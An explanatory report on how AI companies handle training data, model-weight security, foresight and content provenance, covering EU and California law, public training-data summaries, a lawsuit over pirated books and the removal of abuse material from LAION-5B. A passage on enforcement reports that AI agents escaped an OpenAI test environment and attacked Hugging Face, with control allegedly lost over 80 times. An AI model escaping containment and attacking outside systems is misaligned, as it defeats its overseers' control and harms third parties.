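# Data governance, foresight exercises and content provenance in AI companies: what is expected, what is done and how it is checked

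## What AI companies are expected to do, and how anyone can tell whether they do it

Companies that build widely used AI systems face a growing number of expectations about how they handle data, protect their models, anticipate harm and identify the content their systems produce. Most began as promises the companies made in 2023. Several are now law in the European Union and California, with fines for companies that ignore them.

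Data governance means the rules and records a company uses to decide what data it collects, keeps, trains on and deletes, and who may access it. If a person tells a chatbot about a rash and deletes the conversation the next day, those rules determine whether the company erases the text at once, keeps it on a server for a month or uses it to train the next model.

Security at an AI company includes much of what any business does to keep intruders out, but it must also protect an asset specific to AI companies, the finished model. The model is a set of very large files, which an employee with the right permissions could in principle copy like any other files.

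A foresight exercise is a structured attempt to anticipate what a technology may do or cause, using forecasts, scenarios, simulation games or guided listing of harms. For example, before releasing software that imitates voices, a company might have some of its engineers work with a fraud investigator to figure out how a scammer would use it to call someone's grandmother.

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. If a picture of a flooded high street turns up in a family group chat, the family could use provenance information to find out whether a phone took it on Tuesday or an image generator made it. A watermark can carry a little of that information, as a signal in the generated content that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Another way to carry it is Content Credentials, an open standard (also known as C2PA) for attaching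 cryptographically signed provenance records to a file. Marking here means any machine-readable signal that AI made or changed the content. Labelling means a notice that people can see or hear, and a picture can easily have one without the other.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works on tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a common word but sometimes a fragment such as "ing" or a comma. The company developing the model gathers an enormous amount of text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, and software splits it into tokens.

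During training, the model receives a stretch of text from its training data and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text is "The ferry leaves at" and the next token is "noon", to which the model gave a probability of 2 percent. The training software measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that "noon" would get a slightly higher probability there and other tokens slightly lower ones. It then moves on to the next token. After trillions of these corrections, the model predicts text well, which requires it to have learned much of the grammar, facts and style in its training data.

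Those internal numbers are the model weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Further training on example answers and on people's ratings of answers changes the same weights, turning the text predictor into an assistant that replies to questions and declines some requests.

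A language model writes a reply one token at a time. It takes the user's question and gives each possible next token a probability. The software picks one, usually with some chance involved, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply in English takes roughly 400 of these rounds. In many rounds several tokens would do equally well, and a text watermark steers the choice among them in a pattern that a detector can later look for.

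Governments put their demands to the developer because it is best placed to meet them. Nobody can read the whole training text back out of the weights, so only the company has a full record of what went in. The European Commission requires companies to publish summaries of their training data partly because information about its sources is limited. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and can also retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The software has to add a watermark while it is generating the content, and no reader can restore a missing one once plain text has left the company's servers. Foresight also falls to the developer, which works with a new model before the public does and so has the best chance of noticing what it might do.

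The argument is weaker for companies that publish their model weights for anyone to download. These companies have nothing left to guard, and whoever runs a copy of the model controls how it generates output, including any watermark.

### From promises to duties

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined on 12 September. In the September text, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outsiders and their own staff, to develop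 ways of telling users that content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", and to research the risks that AI poses to society. The text does not address what data a company may train on. On the day of the July announcement, an Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments called for outside oversight but did not name an auditor or anyone to hold the companies to account. Researchers have since scored the companies on their promises.

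On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine practices for companies developing the most advanced AI. Six of the nine repeated promises that many leading companies had made in July, including securing model weights and identifying AI-generated material. The additions included controls on the data that goes into a model, and audits of that data by the company and by outsiders. The list also mentioned expert forecasts as something a company might consult when it assesses a model's risks. It had no legal force, and the government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". Leading companies published their own safety policies the same day because the Technology Secretary had asked them to, according to the UK Government's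 *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

The EU's AI Act was the first of these instruments to be binding. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains. The act distinguishes providers, companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market, from deployers, organisations such as publishers that use an AI system in their work. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models have further obligations, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) links to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control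 over the AI.

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise breaches of these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Duties to mark and label AI-generated content began on the same day. Companies can show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models by, among other ways, signing and following a voluntary code of practice. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that Meta refused to sign the code and that xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the act.

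California moved over the same period, one statute at a time:

- **28 September 2024.** The state enacted a law on training data, whose text is in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). Developers of generative AI had until 1 January 2026 to post a description of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contains personal information.
- **29 September 2025.** The governor signed SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reports. From the following January it has obliged the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model nears them.
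- **2 August 2026.** The California AI Transparency Act became operative. Large providers had to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and offer the public a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).
- **30 September 2026.** The state rewrote that act and extended it to smaller providers, a change that Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes.

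These laws differ a good deal in how much discretion they give the company. The training data statute prescribes what a developer must disclose. SB 53 requires a framework describing the company's own approach to securing model weights, so the company largely writes the standard by which others will judge it.

### Four grades of evidence

Outsiders can judge whether a company does any of this from four grades of evidence, which differ in how much access the checker has to the company.

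The lowest grade of evidence is **the company's own statement**, such as a blog post, a safety framework or a summary of training data. For much of what happens inside an AI company, it is the only evidence available. Such statements carry somewhat more weight in California than they did in 2023, because SB 53 forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company may also black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, provided it keeps the full version for five years.

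**An outsider's test of the public product** needs no permission. Anyone can generate a picture, crop it, save it in another format and check whether the detector still recognises it. California's transparency act made this easier. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the act, in its original form, required the provider's tool to accept a file or a web address and report whether the provider's own system had made or altered the content. Such tests work well for marks and labels but poorly for a company's internal practices. A researcher can sometimes get a chatbot to recite a passage from its training data, which is good evidence that the passage was there, but this method cannot show that the company left something out.

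In **an audit with inside access**, an independent examiner reviews a company's documents, logs or unreleased models, or speaks to its staff. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the catastrophic risks of each new frontier model. California went further in 2026 with laws that the governor's office describes as the first American standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. When an audit depends on an agreement with the company, the company has a say in what the auditor sees and what the public can read, so it is worth checking the audit's scope before its conclusions.

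**An investigation by a regulator or court** can compel answers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models: it may demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrections. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is fairly small, with 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

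Investigators must also learn that an incident has happened. In July 2026, AI agents, programs in which a model acts on its own over many steps, escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The regulator therefore started from the lowest grade of evidence, despite its new powers.

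California's response to the same incident suggests that legal compulsion can get some information from a company, but not all of it. The state's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about how closely it watched its experiments, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Even so, by his account in the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of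 its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no outside test of ChatGPT could have produced.

These are one party's allegations, and no court has ruled on them yet. The four grades rank access, not reliability, so a watermark test that anyone can repeat may well deserve more confidence than a complaint.

### Policy, practice and effect

Whether a company has published a policy, whether it follows that policy and whether the practice works are three separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a company announces that it watermarks every image it generates. The announcement shows that the policy exists. Someone who generates a thousand images and finds the watermark in all of them has confirmed the practice, at least for those images. Whether the watermark works depends on how often the detector still finds it after people have cropped and compressed the images, and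 on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags.

SB 53 covers the first two findings and little else. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess whether its precautions are effective, but on a plain reading, a company that writes a weak framework and follows it fully satisfies the quoted clause.

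When a practice fails, the right response depends on the cause. A fine might help if a company carried out a known method badly, but not if nobody has found a method yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause. In some cases, experts do not yet agree on what a company should do. In others, AI companies' new practices conflict with established risk management. In the rest, everyone agrees on the right practice, but companies carry it out badly.

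The OpenAI complaint touches all three findings. OpenAI's stated policy, as it assured the public, was to test dangerous models in secure environments under constant watch. The attorney general disputes that it did so in practice. As for effect, the agents got out, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If that is right, the company could not have accurately described its own security that week, even if it meant to be honest.

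## The EU's public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Providers must use a template supplied by the Commission's AI Office. Companies that release their models under open-source licences are exempt from some of the act's other duties, but not from this one. A summary is a company's statement about itself, which is the lowest grade of evidence, although the AI Office chooses the questions.

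The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the summaries' intended readers. The summaries should help copyright holders enforce their rights and give members of the public a better idea of whether a company trained on their personal data. Researchers can use them to look for a model's likely blind spots, and businesses that build on the model can check whether its training data is varied enough for their own customers.

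A regional newspaper that suspects a chatbot was trained on its archive cannot inspect the model to check. Before the AI Act, it could do little more than write to the company and hope for a reply.

### Filling in the template

The first part of the template covers general information. The provider identifies itself, the exact versions of the model and any existing model it built on. It describes the types of content and the languages in the data, and gives the date it last collected any. It indicates the size of the data by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the boxes are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two models could share the middle box even if one had trained on thousands of times as much text as the other.

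The second part, on data sources, is the longest. How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from:

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets that others compiled | The name of each large dataset, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
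| Other private datasets from third parties | The names of the main ones if the public already knows of them, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it crawled | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generated | The names of the models, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
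| Anything else, such as books the company scanned | A description in the provider's own words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. A provider that uses a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, must list the top 10 percent of crawled domains by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies may instead list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

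The third part covers how the provider processed the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and the provider must explain how it finds and respects those reservations. The provider also describes, in general terms, how it removed illegal content.

The newspaper can now look for its domain in the list, and if the domain is there, the newspaper has good grounds to complain or ask for a licence fee. But a crawl of two million domains would produce a list of 200,000, and a small newspaper could easily be missing from it. The Commission recommends that companies tell such a publisher on request whether they scraped its site, but this is voluntary. The newspaper's archive may also have reached the model through Common Crawl, a free public copy of a large part of the web. In that case the provider only has to name Common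 Crawl, because the domain list covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it.

### Trade secrets and deadlines

To protect trade secrets, the Commission's template does not require providers to reveal the exact mix of their data, identify individual works or explain precisely how they select data. Providers also need not name the publishers they have licences with, because the Commission reasons that those publishers already know. This makes sense for the publishers that signed, but a competing publisher trying to work out what its own archive is worth learns only that the provider has licensed some text.

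Open Future, a European digital policy group, had proposed a template with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the group complains that the Commission's broad ranges leave "considerable room for ambiguity".

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish the summary by the day a new model reaches the EU market. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps where the records no longer exist or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they explain the gaps. The act's general maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €300 million for a company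 with €10 billion in sales.

The extra time for older models covered the ones most people were using. When the template came out, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had gained two years to comply, and that companies might extend the delay by presenting new models as updates of old ones.

### From five summaries to eighty

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit are at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz is at Mozilla. They published the study at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name. One researcher scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second checks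 the scores.

The answers are used to assess transparency, meaning how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and usefulness, meaning whether readers can find the document, understand it and act on it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz weighted the questions from 1 to 25 by their own judgement of importance (*Methodology*, 2026). The provider's name has a weight of 5 and the format of a date has a weight of 1. A score of 95 percent or more earns an A+, 50 percent a C, and anything under 25 percent an F.

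The graders count the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more, so a company can lose marks without breaking the law. They also assume that what a company writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, and nobody has checked the summaries against the training data. An A+ therefore shows only that a company filled in the form well.

When researchers at the AI Accountability Lab first searched, in January 2026, they found four summaries and one Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, more than five months after the duty to publish began. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, after enforcement had begun, and the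 running table in its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 at the start of December. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines got companies to publish.

It did not get them to publish much. Of the 80 summaries, the lab has graded 64:

| Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias (two summaries) | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus and Apertus 1.5) | A and B+ | A+ |
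| Google (two) | C+ | C |
| OpenAI (six) | C+ | D+ |
| xAI (two) | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral (five) | C | C |
| Anthropic (eight) | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta (three) | C | D+ |

Pleias is a small French company that trains its models on open data, and Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions. Neither Pleias nor the Swiss institutions have a legal department comparable to Google's or OpenAI's, so the paperwork burden cannot explain the gap.

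A better explanation may be that some providers have less to disclose. Bria AI, which makes image generators, trains only on licensed data, and disclosing that takes little more than ticking a box. Its summaries earned a B+ and an A+. A company that has crawled millions of websites has to answer many more questions, and its answers could expose it to more legal claims.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The list is preliminary, and some entries are arguable. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that one document might cover both if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ much from it. The list also includes small providers, such as Bria with its newer model FIBO 1.5.

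Some documents may be hard to find, since the EU keeps no central register. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz ask the AI Office to set one up.

### Two summaries, entry by entry

The January study has section-by-section scores for Apertus, the best of the first five documents, and for Microsoft's Phi-4, the worst. These are the transparency scores, in percent:

| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
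|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| General information | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| Public datasets | 100 | 3.7 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 53.9 |
| Crawled web pages | 100 | 0 |
| User data | 100 | 0 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 | 8.9 |
| Data processing | 100 | 52.0 |
| Overall | 92.9 | 33.3 |

The Swiss team's and Microsoft's summaries are about equally good at the start, where the provider describes the document and the model. They differ from the first question about where the data came from. The Swiss team filled in every field, writing "not applicable" where a field did not apply, and lost a few points only for adding irrelevant detail. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Its summary omitted the section on user data, so a reader cannot tell whether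 Microsoft trained the model on anyone's conversations.

The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft. Some of the Swiss team's perfect scores were probably easy to get, because a provider that did not use a kind of data can answer "no" and the scorers skip the remaining questions. Microsoft called its file a "Data Summary" but may not have meant it as the summary the law requires. It released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish one.

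A single grade is also less reliable than it looks. In its summary for the newer Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) names all four versions of the model, links to them and gives an email address for questions. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5*, the evaluators note that the institute declared using crawlers but gave no details about them. The grades on that page are a C and a C+, while the lab's running table has a B+ and an A+ for the same summary. The lab may have revised its view, or the two pages may be out of sync.

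### What the largest companies left out

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's review of the 39 summaries it had found by August, is more informative than the grades. The template explicitly requires a list of crawled domains, but the reviewers found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The summaries therefore lack the entry that would be most useful to the regional newspaper.

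Most providers reported using Common Crawl but did not give the version. The project periodically publishes a new copy of the web, so a publisher that knew the version could check whether its site was included. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Website owners usually have to block a crawler by name, so this omission also makes it harder to opt out of future training.

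Other entries were vague. Google used one document for a whole "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", though the models in it differ considerably. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate documents for their models. Anthropic said it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, without saying when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a filter for illegal content, and xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its summary for Grok. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

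### The companies' side and the AI Office's inquiry

OpenAI told Axios that it is publishing training data summaries in line with the act (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). In January, when neither company had published any summaries, OpenAI and Google told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues.

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The researchers, who know this kind of documentation well, found it hard to work out how best to answer some of the questions, and they want the AI Office to issue a guide. Confusion might excuse a delay or a clumsy description, but it is a poor excuse for a missing domain list, because the template sets out what to list and gives "example.com" as a sample entry.

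Lawsuits are a more likely reason for vague summaries. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright litigation has given AI companies an incentive to be opaque about their data. Potential claimants would learn from a detailed summary whom to sue and over what, whereas a company that publishes a vague one risks a fine only if the AI Office decides to pursue the matter.

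The office sent its first formal requests for information in August and has also asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the outlet that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. A company that fails to answer a formal request gets a second one, and if it ignores that too, the Commission can fine it solely for not responding.

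Mätzler reports that the office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. These could matter more than the requests, since an engineer who worked on a dataset knows things that no summary contains. At the start of December, the AI Accountability Lab said the investigation into the summaries was still under way.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and order corrections. It will not go through the data work by work or check whether a company trained on a particular text. The Commission leaves that to the courts and to copyright and data protection law. If a company listed nine large datasets and left out a tenth, the form would still look complete to the office.

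### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's training data law, AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or synthetic data. The law is broader than the EU rule in one respect, because it covers systems released since the start of 2022 and gives their developers no extra time to comply. But there is no official template, and developers need not list the domains they crawled.

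According to Orr, OpenAI's disclosure under the law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The company does not tell copyright holders explicitly whether their work is included. Almost any large AI company could publish the same list, so a reader learns very little from it about OpenAI in particular. In December 2025, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index similarly found that the composition of training data was among the most opaque aspects of the industry's AI systems.

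xAI challenged the law in federal court. The company argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. OpenAI's disclosure weakens the trade secrets argument, because it suggests that a developer can respond to the law, at least for now, without revealing much that a competitor could use.

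*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the laws on both sides of the Atlantic partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" for AI. Orr doubts that even a detailed list of sources is enough, because it would not explain why a company chose a source, how its crawlers are set to prioritise pages, or who judged the result good enough to train on. He thinks nobody can hold a company to account without this information. The criticism is fair if the concern is bias, since a crawler that fetches older, well-linked English pages first shapes a model in ways that no list of domains would reveal. It matters less to the newspaper, which mainly wants to know whether its archive was included.

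### What a lawsuit revealed about Anthropic's books

Three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books without permission. Under American court procedure, the company had to hand over internal records and let the authors' lawyers question its staff. In an order of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup set out what the lawyers had found.

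In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it spent millions of dollars on printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated files even after deciding not to train on them any more.

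Alsup ruled that fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, covered training a model on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought. It did not cover downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library, so the outcome depended on how Anthropic had acquired the books and what it had kept.

No public summary had disclosed any of this, and none was due yet, because the order came out before either the EU's duty or California's took effect. The EU template probably would not have revealed it anyway. Books3 comes to roughly 25 billion tokens, at around 130,000 tokens a book. A company that trained on a trillion tokens of public datasets would not have to name it, because the threshold would be 30 billion. Library Genesis is large enough to pass the threshold if a company trained on most of it, but a summary covers only data used in training, so files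 that a company only stores do not count. The scanned books would go under "other sources", where a one-sentence description might be enough. In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

The two sides settled before the trial on the pirated copies, and Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. It requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries. It covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over its models' outputs. To help authors claim their share, the settlement's administrators put a searchable list of the books online. Authors could use it to check for a particular book, which none of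 the EU summaries would have let them do.

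## Removing illegal and dangerous material from training data

Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated books because of how it had acquired them, but developers also remove material because of what it contains. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in most countries. Text about dangerous biology is mostly legal, and doctors and vaccine researchers need it, but a company may not want its model to learn all of it. Providers describe how they removed illegal content only in general terms in the "data processing" part of the EU template, so the best evidence comes from an open dataset and published experiments.

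### Matching fingerprints in LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of links to images, for training and studying AI models. According to LAION (2023), the list has more than 5.85 billion entries, all from Common Crawl, and contains no images itself. Each entry pairs a link with the image's caption and a few estimates, such as how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. Anyone training a model on the list downloads the images from the links. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, did this with parts of the list.

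LAION had tried to filter out illegal images with keywords and its own image classifier. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes public chats that suggest LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that some might get through. Nobody had measured the problem, partly because it is illegal for most people to search for such images.

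The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, searched for known child abuse images without having to look at them by comparing file fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of abuse images they have already identified, and a computer can check other files against those lists. An exact fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel does, but a perceptual fingerprint, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can still match after someone has resized or compressed the picture.

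David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, explained the procedure in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). His team selected the entries most likely to be illegal and sent the links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images so that Stanford never had to download them. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally view the images and rule out false matches. Thiel's team then searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones and put those through PhotoDNA too.

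This method finds only images that are already on a list. To find others, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and the Canadian centre reviewed the top results. The team also compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's own records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because about 30 percent of the links the team checked were already dead. Thiel guessed that the dataset contained two to five times as many instances as he had found.

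### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first, so the complaint seems reasonable.

Deleting only the illegal links from the list would have exposed them, because anyone could have compared the cleaned version with copies of the old one that were in circulation. According to LAION (2024), the organisation matched its records against more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. To avoid exposing them, it also removed tens of millions of other links that its software rated as probably explicit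 and whose captions looked suspicious.

LAION released the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. One version leaves out about 65 million of the original entries, of which only about one in 29,000 was a match. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most of the explicit images. Researchers have to apply for access to either version, and LAION advises against using them to build commercial products.

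The figure of 2,236 is a good count of the links that LAION could match in mid-2024, many of which were probably dead. LAION goes too far in calling it an upper bound and saying it refutes claims of many thousands. LAION compared exact fingerprints, which miss altered copies, and no list contains images that nobody has reported yet.

### Copies and trained models

LAION could delete only the copies it controlled. It urged everyone else to delete their copies or remove every entry missing from the new version, but it could not force them to.

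Cleaning the list also did not change models already trained on the pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, and that there were probably thousands derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), he called on legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of it for download. Runway, which had worked with Stable Diffusion's developer, had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face by the time PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) appeared. This did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. That November, a Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) found that offenders still used models derived from version 1.5 more than any others.

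Retraining the model without the illegal images might not have been enough. According to Thiel's report, the images probably influenced the model's output, but a model can also combine things it learned from legal pictures. He therefore argued for changing the kinds of material such datasets include.

### Amazon's scans of its own data

Stanford could do this work because LAION had published its list. For most commercial models, only the developer can run such a check. *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Amazon checked its training data, notified NCMEC in 2025 of hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images, and removed them before training. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also scanned their data and reported suspected material. Meta and Anthropic said they scan too, and Anthropic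 said it had not reported any.

NCMEC called Amazon's reports "inactionable", and Amazon said it had no details about where the images came from. Amazon had also deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says NCMEC learned of this only about a week before the story ran.

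A loose match does almost no harm if the developer only deletes the picture, since it has billions more. It matters much more if the developer also files a report, because someone may have to follow it up. Reports can also mislead the public. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form, and for six months journalists and senators took its 380,000 reports from early 2025 as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images, although none of the reports involved such images.

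### A word screen and a classifier

A filter for dangerous knowledge has to judge what each text is about, across hundreds of millions of documents. It can't rely on matching digital fingerprints, because the same fact can appear in a journal article, a lecture transcript or an exam question.

Filtering the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns, is meant to keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all. The usual alternatives come after pretraining. A company can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, and it can screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. These methods leave the knowledge in the model, and anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening.

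O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach. They worked at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter has two stages:

1. **A word screen.** Software checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the dataset, and more than 90 percent pass at this point. Looking up words is so cheap that the cost hardly matters.
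2. **A classifier.** A small language model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. It estimates how likely each one is to be about the dangerous topic, and the filter removes those above a threshold.

Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, even with both stages running on all the data.

### Counting the errors

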